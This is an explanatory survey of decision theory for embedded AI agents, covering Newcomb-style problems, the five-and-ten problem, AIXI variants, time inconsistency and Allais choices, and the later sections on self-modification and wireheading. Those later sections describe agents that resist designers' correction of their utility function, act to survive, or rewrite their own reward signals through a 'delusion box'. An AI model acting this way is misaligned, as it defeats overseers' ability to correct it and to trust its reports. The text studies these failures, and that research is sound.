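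Paying has no effect on the termites, though. If one house in a hundred has them, people who would pay lose 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990 on average, and people who would refuse lose $10,000. Evidential agents therefore end up poorer here, so the argument that favored them for ending up richer now counts against them.

Evidential theory does have the advantage of needing only probabilities. A causal agent also needs a causal graph, and if the graph is wrong, the agent will get wrong answers about the effects of its interventions. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that probabilistic independence is much better understood than causal independence.

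### Scoring the algorithm or the policy

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third reading, *functional decision theory*. The agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. They compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators that both add 6288 and 1048. It makes no sense to imagine one showing a different sum while the other still shows 7336. A predictor with a good model of the agent in effect runs the same calculation, so if the agent's output were different, her prediction would be too.

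The agent therefore intervenes on the output of its function instead of on its physical movement. In Newcomb's problem this gives 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, as in the evidential calculation. But whether the parasite or the termites are present doesn't depend on the function's output, so the agent pets the kitten and refuses to pay the letter's sender.

A causal theorist will object that taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this holds the prediction fixed while changing the decision, which is like imagining that a working calculator gives a wrong sum. Each way of imagining alternatives has its own notion of one action being better "whatever else is true", so they don't think this notion can settle which way is right. *Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, also rejects the causal version of the principle but defends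 taking both boxes with a different argument.

The river robot's tree can show what causal reasoning may cost. Suppose the traffic on the highway consists of other robots that run the same program and set out at the same time. If the program chooses the highway, it is clear with probability one third. If the program chooses the side road, which never jams, the highway is certain to be clear. By evidential or functional reasoning,

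highway = ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 4 = 6

side road = 8

and the robot takes the side road. A causal robot holds the traffic fixed at whatever it expects. If it expects to take the side road, it thinks the highway is clear and worth 10, so it wants to switch. If it expects to take the highway, it thinks the highway is worth 6, so it wants to switch back. Its beliefs are stable only if it gives each road a probability of one half, which makes the chance of a clear highway two thirds and both roads worth 8. If all the robots then make the same pseudorandom choice, each averages 7, when it could have had 8.

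Yudkowsky and Soares find the same instability in the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death was always going to find him. The philosopher James Joyce accepts this kind of balance as the solution for a causal agent.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred version of functional decision theory, the agent scores whole policies rather than single actions. A card game in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows why this can matter. Alice receives a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well about Alice, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar whenever her card is high, or 50 cents on average. If she never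 shows a card, Bob says one half every time and she loses 25 cents. Alice would therefore show a low card if she scored only that action, but would keep it hidden if she scored policies.

An evidential agent that makes several decisions in a row has a similar choice. It can condition on its next action alone or on everything it plans to do, and Everitt and his co-authors find that the two can give different probabilities for the next observation. They find only one natural way to extend causal decision theory to a sequence of decisions.

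The main difficulty for functional decision theory is that a function has only one output for a given input, so an agent that considers a different output must reason about something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares do this with a graph of everything that depends on the function's output, but nobody has a general method for finding such a graph. They call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The graph is fairly easy to draw for an exact copy of the agent, but much harder for a person who thinks only a little like it.

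### When the agent can predict its own choice

Newcomb's predictor knows something about the agent's choice, and the agent may know it too. Demski and Garrabrant call an agent *embedded* if it is part of the environment it is trying to model. Its decision is then a fact about that environment. An agent that follows the standard rules of probability gives probability 1 to everything that is logically certain, so if it knows its own source code and inputs, it already knows what it will do.

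Every other action a then has probability zero, and the evidential formula breaks down:

P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a) = 0/0

One response is that the agent shouldn't have probabilities for its own choices. The philosopher Isaac Levi holds that someone still deliberating has no beliefs about which option they will choose. Joyce disagrees, but notes that causal decision theory can do without these probabilities.

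A *conditional probability system* can also specify what an agent would believe if an event of probability zero happened. Halpern and his co-authors use one to model agents that observe something they had thought impossible. Its rules make the beliefs consistent with one another but don't guarantee that they are sensible. An agent that is certain it will take a $5 bill could consistently believe that if it took a $10 bill instead, the $10 bill would be worth nothing.

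Everitt and his co-authors require the agent's model to give every action a probability above zero. This makes the formula well defined, but a small probability can still produce absurd results, as another case from Yudkowsky and Soares shows. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it reverse its choice, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose an evidential agent believes that it always takes the $1 unless a ray strikes. Taking the $100 would then mean that it had been struck, so it values that action at 100 − 1,000 = −900. It therefore takes the $1, which makes its belief true.

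### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that uses logical proof can make a similar mistake without any probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant give it a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The world is a short program that pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent knows this program and its own source code, and it follows this procedure:

1. Spend a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y".
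2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

With enough time to search, the agent always takes the five, even though the ten is worth more. To see why, let S be the statement "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0".

Suppose S has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0 and takes the five. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets 5. The second half is also true, because the agent didn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if S has a proof, S is true.

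The agent can make this argument too, so it can prove that a proof of S would make S true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself. So S has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the five.

Every step is logically valid, and S is true. The mistake is in the design, which uses a logical "if" as though it described what the action would lead to. Once the agent takes the five, "if I take the ten, I get 0" and "if I take the ten, I get 10" are both true, because the agent doesn't take the ten. Only the second describes how the world program works, but the agent's procedure acts on the first. More thinking doesn't correct the error, because the agent never takes the ten and so never sees how much it would get.

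The agent could instead search short proofs first and act on the first one that gives a value for each bill. In this simple world, it then takes the ten. But if someone replaces the world program with a more complicated one that does the same thing, the proof with the correct values gets longer while the misleading one hardly does, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

### What the repairs cost

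One fix is *forced exploration*, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at random. As long as the agent can't predict when it will explore, it can't prove that it won't take the ten, and it eventually learns what the ten pays. Exploration also helps with cosmic rays. If a ray strikes once in a million choices and the agent explores once in a hundred, a ray causes only about one in 10,000 of the times it takes the $100, so it values the $100 at about $99.90.

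The obvious drawback is that the agent sometimes deliberately takes the worse option. If it has learned to take $10 over $5 but picks the $5 once in a hundred choices, it loses 5 cents per choice on average. A more serious problem is that an action taken at random may have different results from the same action taken as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, or may not think it worth punishing, so the agent learns that stealing is profitable. If the agent stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and wouldn't hire it.

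Intervention deals with the five-and-ten problem. The agent replaces its own decision in the world program with "ten", runs the program and gets 10. This works even if the agent is certain to take the five, because an intervention doesn't divide by the probability of the action. But the agent first has to find where its decision is made in the program. If a predictor in the same world also runs the agent's code, the agent must decide whether to replace the decision in one place or both. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes both boxes if it replaces only its own decision, and one box if it also replaces the predictor's copy.

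The remaining repair is to treat actions as inputs from outside. The world model is then a function that takes any action and returns probabilities for what follows, as in Savage's theory. The agent never predicts its own actions, so none of them can have probability zero. People usually describe decision problems this way, and the river robot's tree is an example. Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who does so has already separated the agent from the world, which is most of the difficulty. An embedded agent has to make that separation itself, and Savage's theory doesn't specify how.

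This seems the right choice for a chess program, because the board contains no information about the program except its moves, but it is a poor one for a program whose environment includes copies of itself, people who have read its code, or the computer it runs on.

### AIXI outside and inside its environment

AIXI, Hutter's agent that considers every computable hypothesis, treats its actions as inputs to the world from outside. To evaluate an action, it feeds the action to every hypothesis that fits its history and takes a weighted average of the results. Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but isn't part of the game.

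None of AIXI's hypotheses can describe a world that contains AIXI, because they are all programs and no program can compute what AIXI does. AIXI also assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, which is false of any agent that runs on a physical computer.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct way of making AIXI part of the world it models. Their *joint AIXI* predicts its actions and percepts as a single sequence, using a mixture of computable hypotheses. The mixture gives every finite sequence a positive probability, so the agent can condition on any action without dividing by zero. But a hypothesis also gains weight when it correctly predicts the agent's own actions. The agent's choices therefore change its beliefs about the environment, which makes joint AIXI a kind of evidential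 agent.

Researchers had mostly assumed that such an agent would fail. Wyeth and Hutter prove one failure in perhaps the simplest possible environment, where each percept copies the action the agent has just taken. For some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match the action. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct percepts shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI's predictor keeps that probability above a fixed positive number whatever the actions are, so its confidence in the next percept must approach 1.

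The result depends on an adversary choosing a sequence of actions that no program could generate. Wyeth and Hutter assume this worst case because joint AIXI's actions, like AIXI's, come from a process outside its hypotheses. But joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence, so they don't know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

They also prove that the predictor learns every deterministic computable environment if it scales up its probabilities to total 1 at each step, which is Solomonoff's remedy for hypotheses that stop predicting. Its probability for the correct next percept then approaches 1, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. The theorem also covers only the percepts that follow actions the agent takes, so it guarantees nothing about an action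 the agent never tries, such as taking the ten.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of *reflective AIXI*, an earlier design by other researchers. Its hypotheses can use a *reflective oracle*, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that themselves use the oracle. This lets the hypotheses describe the agent itself, so the agent no longer has to treat its own actions as coming from an adversary. The design still assumes unlimited computing power.

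Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use the same device for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent's predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses, even when that universe contains other learning agents. These agents reason evidentially, so an agent can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma because it expects the copy to do the same.

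Their work also explains why such an agent would expect others to resemble it. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so an agent that favours short descriptions initially gives the universe with similar agents more weight. This is a good reason to use one's own choice as evidence about other agents, but it doesn't solve the problem of the termite letter, where the evidence is genuine and an evidential agent still loses money by acting on it.

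## Will the agent carry out the plan it scored highest?

The score of a branch is right only if the agent will still want to make the later choices it assumes when it reaches them. The river robot valued the highway at 8.8 because it expected to go direct on a clear road and turn back in a jam. If it would instead make the detour on a clear road, the highway is worth only 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4, and the robot should have taken the side road and the ferry, a route worth 8.

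### An agent that keeps one utility function

An agent can count on this if it keeps a single utility function over complete histories and changes its probabilities only by conditioning on what it observes. To prove it, pick some later time and let h range over the situations the agent could be in by then. By the law of total expectation, the expected utility of a plan π is the average of its expected utilities in those situations:

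EU(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) · EU(π | h)

Suppose π is optimal at the start, but when the agent reaches a situation h\* that had a positive probability, another continuation scores higher by d. A plan that matches π everywhere except after h\*, where it uses the better continuation, reaches h\* with the same probability as π and does equally well in every other situation. Its expected utility at the start was therefore higher than π's by P(h\*) × d, so π wasn't optimal.

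For example, suppose waiting in the jam were worth 5 instead of 2. Turning back is worth 4, so a plan to turn back would score 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 lower than a plan to wait, and the robot would have planned to wait from the start.

The agent can still change course for other reasons. It may find an action that its world model left out, or be indifferent between two continuations. The proof also assumes that changing the choice in one situation doesn't affect the others, which can fail if somebody predicts the agent's policy. This is why Alice, in the earlier card game, would plan to hide a low card but want to show it once she held one.

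Where the proof applies, the agent has no reason to give anything up to remove one of its future options, because it will take that option only if doing so also scores higher by its present standards.

### Discounting by delay

Suppose an agent can have 10 points on day 10 or 15 points on day 12. It multiplies each reward by 1/(1 + delay in days), a form of *hyperbolic discounting*.

| Seen from | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 12 |
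|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| Day 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Day 8 | 3.33 | 3 |
| Day 10 | 10 | 5 |

On day 0, the agent plans to wait for the 15 points on day 12. On day 10, it takes the 10 points instead, although it has learned nothing new. On day 0, a point on day 12 has 11/13, or about 85%, of the weight of a point on day 10. By day 10, this ratio has fallen to a third. With a constant discount factor of 0.9 per day, the ratio would be 0.81 on every day, and the agent would wait.

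People make similar reversals. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Multiplying each amount by 1/(1 + κ × delay in days) reproduces both choices for any κ above 0.1.

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) studies the problem for a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time. It shows that under the best plan, a little extra consumption has the same discounted value at every date. If utility is the logarithm of the amount consumed, each day's share is proportional to its weight. With the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3, a person with 110 units plans to consume 60, 30 and 20 over three days. On the second day they have 50 units left and the weights are 1 and 1/2, so they now want to consume 33.3 and 16.7 instead of 30 and 20. Strotz calls a person who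 doesn't foresee this change a "spendthrift".

### Which discount weights keep a plan in place

If the weights depend only on the delay, Strotz found that people keep to their plans only when they discount at a constant rate. He called this the "harmony case". Lattimore and Hutter give the condition for a more general agent, which may use a different list of weights at each age. Write d_k(t) for the weight that the agent gives at time k to a reward at time t. The agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a constant α_k such that

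d_k(t) = α_k · d₁(t) for every t ≥ k

In other words, the weights for the remaining steps may all grow or shrink together, but their ratios must stay the same.

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which plan scores highest, so the condition is sufficient. It is also necessary, because if the ratio between two dates' weights changes, some rewards on those dates will make the agent change its mind. In the example above, the ratio falls from 11/13 to 1/3. If the reward on day 12 is 15, the agent will change its mind whenever the reward on day 10 is between 5 and about 12.7.

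If the weights depend only on delay, and w(n) is the weight at a delay of n steps, then the condition requires w(1)/w(0) = w(2)/w(1) = w(3)/w(2) and so on. Each weight is therefore the previous weight multiplied by the same fraction, which is the ordinary discount factor.

Weights can vary more freely if they depend on the calendar date. An agent that counts every reward equally until a fixed retirement date, and none afterwards, satisfies the condition. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne next September 26. If he gives that day extra weight because it is his birthday, the weight stays the same as the day approaches, but if he discounts it because it is far away, the weight rises.

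Small violations, such as rounding errors, do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss, measured by the agent's first set of weights, is limited by the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different times. They also construct an environment where the loss nearly reaches this limit, so small differences can add up over a long life.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

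Suppose that on day 0 someone offers the hyperbolic agent a contract that pays 14 points on day 12 in exchange for giving up the choice between 10 and 15. On day 0, the agent values the contract at 14/13, or about 1.08.

A *naive* agent assumes it will carry out whatever plan looks best now. It declines the contract because it expects to wait for the 15, which is worth 1.15, but on day 10 it takes the 10 instead.

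A *sophisticated* agent predicts that it would take the 10. It therefore compares 1.08 with 0.91 and signs.

A *resolute* agent declines the contract too, but on day 10 it waits because that was its plan.

| Agent | Day 0 | Day 10 | Result | Value seen from day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | declines | takes the 10 | 10 on day 10 | 0.91 |
| Sophisticated | signs | has no choice | 14 on day 12 | 1.08 |
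| Resolute | declines | waits | 15 on day 12 | 1.15 |

Strotz recommends sophistication. Someone who has learned to distrust their future behaviour can *precommit*, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, or can choose a plan that takes their future disobedience into account. *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* (Shefrin, 2025) lists some of Strotz's everyday examples of precommitment, including Christmas savings clubs that pay little interest and academic salaries spread over twelve months instead of nine.

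In their earlier work on decision theories, Everitt, Leike and Hutter attribute time inconsistency to bad planning, because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. This explanation fits the naive agent but not the sophisticated one, which anticipates its actions correctly and still gets 14 when it could have had 15.

Without a contract, the sophisticated agent can do worse than that. In Strotz's problem with 110 units, the agent knows that on the second day it will split whatever is left two to one. Knowing this doesn't change the best first-day amount under logarithmic utility, so the agent still consumes 60, 33.3 and 16.7 over the three days. Consuming 58, 34.3 and 17.7 would be better by the standards of all three days. But the agent can't get this result by consuming 58 on the first day, because it would then split the remaining 52 into 34.7 and 17.3. Shefrin reports the general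 result that consistent plans under hyperbolic discounting are inefficient in this way.

Lattimore and Hutter calculate sophisticated plans by treating the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. They prove that a stable plan exists under the same conditions that guarantee an optimal policy, but there may be several. Suppose an agent can act only once, earns t/(t + 1) for acting at step t, and always cares only about the present step and the next. It prefers to wait if it expects to act at the next step, and to act now otherwise. This makes both "act at any odd step" and "act at any even step" stable. The first earns 1/2 and the second earns 2/3, so the agent at step 1 would choose the second. Lattimore and Hutter take this ambiguity as another reason to give agents consistent weights, which make naive and sophisticated plans equally good.

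The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990. The obvious objection is that on day 10 the resolute agent gives up 10 points for something it now values at 5. If making the plan changed what the agent wants, then its utility function on day 10 isn't the one in the table, and it has no temptation to resist. If its wants didn't change, it needs a reason to follow the plan against its present preferences. A designer can make it follow the plan by storing the plan and having the program execute it without recalculating, which works like a free contract. If the program recalculates at every step, the sophisticated agent is the better model of what it will do.

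### Allais's choices as a tree

An agent that doesn't discount at all can also abandon its plans, if its preferences violate independence. Allais's pair of choices is the standard example:

| Option | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. No utility function u fits both choices, because the first requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be more than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing), and the second requires it to be less.

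The choice between C and D can be laid out as a tree, in which G is a gamble:

```
chance
├── 0.89:  nothing
└── 0.11:  choose
             ├── $1 million for certain
             └── G:  $5 million (10/11)  or  nothing (1/11)
```

A plan to take the million gives option C, and a plan to take G gives option D. Before the chance event, the agent prefers D, so it plans to take G. Suppose it then reaches the choice and considers only what is still possible. It can take a million dollars for certain, or take G and run a one-in-eleven risk of getting nothing. If it likes certainty enough, it abandons its plan and takes the million.

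In a second tree, the 0.89 branch pays $1 million instead of nothing, and the two plans give A and B. An agent that prefers G at that point plans to take the certain million in this tree, but takes G when it reaches the choice. The choice is the same in both trees but the best plans are opposite, so an agent that considers only what can still happen must depart from its best plan in one of them.

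A sophisticated agent foresees its later choice. If it would take the certain million, it should be willing to pay something before the chance event to bind itself to G.

### From consistency to expected utility

In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond turned this conflict into an argument for expected utility, starting from how an agent behaves in decision trees. He assumes that the agent makes the same choice at a given point whether the tree begins there or earlier. He also assumes *consequentialism*, which here means that the choice depends only on the possible consequences and their probabilities, however the tree arranges them.

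Suppose the agent chooses A over B when these are the only options. Now suppose a chance event comes first, so that the agent reaches this choice with probability p and otherwise gets C. By the first assumption, it still chooses A there. The whole tree therefore gives it pA + (1 − p)C, when it could have had pB + (1 − p)C. By consequentialism, it must prefer the first mixture to the second when it chooses between them directly, which is the independence axiom. If the agent's behaviour in trees also satisfies continuity, the agent maximises expected utility.

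The argument only works if the agent faces every possible tree, including every possible C. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) still uses an unrestricted set of finite trees.

*Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically …* sorts the replies from defenders of other theories by the assumption each gives up. Karni and Safra accept that the agent won't follow its original plan, and recommend sophisticated choice. Grant, Kajii and Polak don't treat a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to a simple lottery with the same overall chances. The most common reply, which Machina and McClennen both give, is to reject consequentialism.

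The exact form of the consistency requirement also matters. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, consider three other requirements on behaviour in trees. Each is equivalent to *betweenness*, the condition that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both or worse than both. Betweenness is weaker than independence, and some preferences that satisfy it still produce Allais's choices.

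### Do past risks matter?

Mark Machina objected that Hammond's argument assumes risks stop mattering once they are past. In Machina (1989), *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, the agent instead keeps its original preferences over whole lotteries. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* summarises the idea as conditioning later preferences on the risk the agent has already borne.

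In the first Allais tree, the agent has escaped an 89% risk of getting nothing by the time it chooses. On Machina's view, it should still compare C with D, and so it takes G. In the second tree, it compares A with B and takes the certain million. It carries out both plans, although it chooses differently at two points that offer the same prospects.

Machina's best-known example is a mother who has one treat and two children. She prefers tossing a coin for the treat to giving it to either child outright. Her daughter wins, and her son argues that she should toss again because she had preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat. She refuses because he has already had his chance. Her refusal seems sensible, and it depends on a risk that is now over.

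A defender of expected utility can answer that the outcomes were described too briefly. "The daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the daughter gets the treat because her mother chose her". Similarly, Allais's choices can be consistent with expected utility if the outcomes include the regret of having turned down a certain million. But Hammond's argument then excludes fewer choices, because adding detail to the outcomes can make more choices consistent with the theory.

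Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by supposing that the coin has already landed but the agent hasn't seen the result. They argue that the agent should then consider only the case in which its choice makes a difference. Machina's agent can't accept this, because how much it values a prize depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

In his reply, Machina shows that an agent can violate independence and still keep its plans. Hammond's premise that only the remaining consequences matter is also close to independence, so people who doubt one will probably doubt the other. But Machina's approach makes planning considerably harder in practice, because to evaluate a subtree the agent needs the probabilities and outcomes of branches it can no longer reach, possibly including every risk it has ever run. An expected utility maximiser can ignore those branches,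 which is why it can give the subtree a single value and use backward induction.

### When the utility function may change

So far the agent's utility function over outcomes has stayed the same, even when its discount weights shifted. An agent that can edit its own program might change that function too, so it has to decide whether its present function or its future one should score what happens after the change.

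*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that plays through a text interface. The program receives rewards for legal moves and for winning, and it discovers a bug that lets it enter a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. In the paper's model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the agent's next utility function, so changing the utility function takes no extra time.

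Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. The *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The *ignorant* agent uses its present function and assumes its present policy will keep choosing its moves. The *realistic* agent also uses its present function, but it predicts its modified self will choose the later moves.

Suppose the program scores an average of 0.6 per step while it tries to win, and 0.1 per step once it stops trying. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant score of x per step adds up to 10x after discounting.

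| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of changing it to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, since no future could score higher. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it may alter or damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its utility function.

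The proof for the realistic agent resembles the earlier proof about optimal plans. Suppose an optimal agent switches to a policy that would act worse, by the agent's present utility function, after some observation the agent considers possible. The agent could have scored higher by keeping its present policy, so switching wasn't optimal. By induction, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by the original function. The result covers only situations the agent reaches, and it assumes the agent knows how its actions will modify it. The designer doesn't need to penalise self-modification, and the agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

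The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent will do so only if it anticipates the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its present utility function.

Such an agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function, because the correction lowers its expected score under the current function. An agent designed to update its utility function as it learns what people want may turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also remove any routine that makes it explore, if exploring lowers its expected utility. Scoring plans by the utility function the agent would have later wouldn't solve the correction problem, since the agent would then welcome any change that made its goal easier to achieve, whoever proposed it.

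The ignorant agent makes the same mistake as the naive one, because both assume that their present plan will govern their later choices. The realistic agent corresponds to the sophisticated one. Everitt and colleagues assume a constant discount factor, but the same reasoning suggests that a realistic agent with hyperbolic weights would, if it could edit its program on day 0, permanently fix the ratios between that day's weights. It would then still wait for the 15 on day 10.

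## Does the function score the world or the agent's model of it?

An agent's utility function can only take a description of the world as input. To evaluate an action, the agent uses its world model to describe the predicted state, and the function gives that description a number. This may seem to imply that the agent only wants certain descriptions, much as the philosopher in the first section claimed that a mother only wants to believe her son is well.

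Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* answers this by distinguishing a quotation from what it refers to. To save her son from a truck, a mother has to imagine him alive, which doesn't itself save him. But she uses the imagined outcome only to choose an action. If she takes the action she predicts will lead to "my son is alive", and her prediction is right, her son lives.

Suppose she could instead take a pill that would make her certain he was safe. Her world model predicts two facts about each action:

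| Action | Son alive? | Mother believes he is alive? |
|---|---|---|
| Push him clear | yes | no, because she dies |
| Take the pill | no | yes |

She pushes him if her utility function gives 1 to a "yes" in the first column, and takes the pill if it gives 1 to a "yes" in the second. Both functions score representations, but only the second makes her aim for a belief, because it scores a representation of herself having that belief. Under the first function, the pill can't distort her evaluation of it, because she evaluates it before she takes it.

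An agent can also reasonably want to be in a certain state of mind. *Values*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, gives the example of pain, an internal state people have preferences about. The agent's world model then has to include the agent itself.

### An agent that controls its own sensors

Some designs score only what the agent observes. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines how such agents would behave if they could rewrite their own observations. In the paper's thought experiment, a *delusion box* sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. Part of each action affects the environment, and the rest is a program for the box. If the environment sends observation o and the box runs program d, the agent observes d(o). The initial program leaves observations unchanged.

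Ring and Orseau consider four agents modelled on AIXI. The *reinforcement-learning* agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it would program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it can earn without the box. Using the box is worth at least p per step, and not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds, and the agent can bring p as close to 1 as necessary by exploring the environment.

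The *goal-seeking* agent gets utility from certain observations, such as a message that a parcel has arrived, and that utility halves with every step of delay. If the box can produce these observations in three steps and the real work takes ten, the agent will use the box once p exceeds 1/2⁷, or 1/128. The *prediction-seeking* agent scores a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly, so it makes the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.

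Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It seeks observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and it learns nothing about the environment from a box that it programs itself.

Ring and Orseau offer these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", which are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. They point out that agents using the box do exactly what their utility functions require. The reinforcement-learning agent can falsify its reward and leave its other observations intact, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves to the world. They also consider a reinforcement-learning agent whose program the environment can overwrite. In a simple case, losing its program is the only thing that can lower this agent's reward, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

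### Scoring the state behind the observations

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations. It then applies the utility function to the states in that model. Because the agent may not know which states occurred, the utility of a history h is an average:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

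where q is the inferred model, z is a possible sequence of its hidden states, and u_q is the utility function written in the model's terms.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a bit that takes a new random value every four steps. At each step the agent bets on the bit's next value. A sensor shows the current value, but the agent can override the reading. An agent that watches the bit bets correctly on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so its average score is (3 × 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps overriding the sensor, it loses track of the bit and averages 0.5.

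These are the scores when the function compares the bet with the bit. If the function instead compared the bet with the sensor reading, the agent could score 1 by making every reading match its bet.

| What the function compares with the bet | Watch the bit | Override the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reading | 0.875 | 1 |
| The inferred bit | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The two agents can have the same world model and predict the same results from overriding the sensor. They choose differently because their utility functions score different parts of that prediction.

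The model has to account for the agent's actions as well as its observations. Otherwise, if the agent set a reading itself, it would treat that reading as evidence about the bit.

Hibbard's function doesn't directly reward honest observation. The agent keeps the sensor working because better information leads to better choices, which is also why the river robot would pay for a traffic report. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need observations and so would place no extra value on them.

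*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a similar result. It splits the state into an inner state and a self-delusion that distorts what the agent perceives. An agent that maximises reward has an incentive to deceive itself, but one whose utility depends only on the inner state does not. Hibbard considers his own functions different in spirit from those in this proof.

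"Wireheading" refers to rats that neglected eating to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013), concludes that wireheading remains an unsolved problem for self-improving agents above a certain level of ability. Hibbard argues from two examples and acknowledges that he doesn't prove that any broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion, so his paper doesn't refute Yampolskiy's conclusion.

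His approach also depends on an accurate model. If the betting agent wrongly believed that overriding the sensor changed the bit itself, it would expect to score 1 by doing so but would actually score 0.5. In a simpler case from Hibbard's web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

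Even with an accurate model, it matters what the utility function scores. If it scores how satisfied people are, the agent may be able to raise its score by changing the people. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes evaluating outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time. If the function uses the judgements people had before the agent acted, making them easier to please doesn't raise the score.

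### When a better model lacks the old terms

One advantage of a utility function over observations is that it still applies if the agent replaces its whole theory of the world, because the possible observations stay the same. A function over inferred states may then stop making sense, because it is defined in terms of a particular model.

Hibbard's agent has not yet learned a model when its designer writes the utility function, so the function includes a description that the agent must later match to something in its model. In his other example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed". The agent sees two bits, which usually repeat a sequence of seven readings. Two bits alone can't produce this sequence, so the agent infers a third, hidden bit, which fits the description. If it had inferred two hidden bits, the description would have been ambiguous. Hibbard says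 an agent that finds no match may fail or keep searching.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two difficulties for a designer who wants an agent to make diamonds. The designer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, because physics may still be incomplete. Even a designer who knows exactly what diamonds are may not know how to find them in the agent's model.

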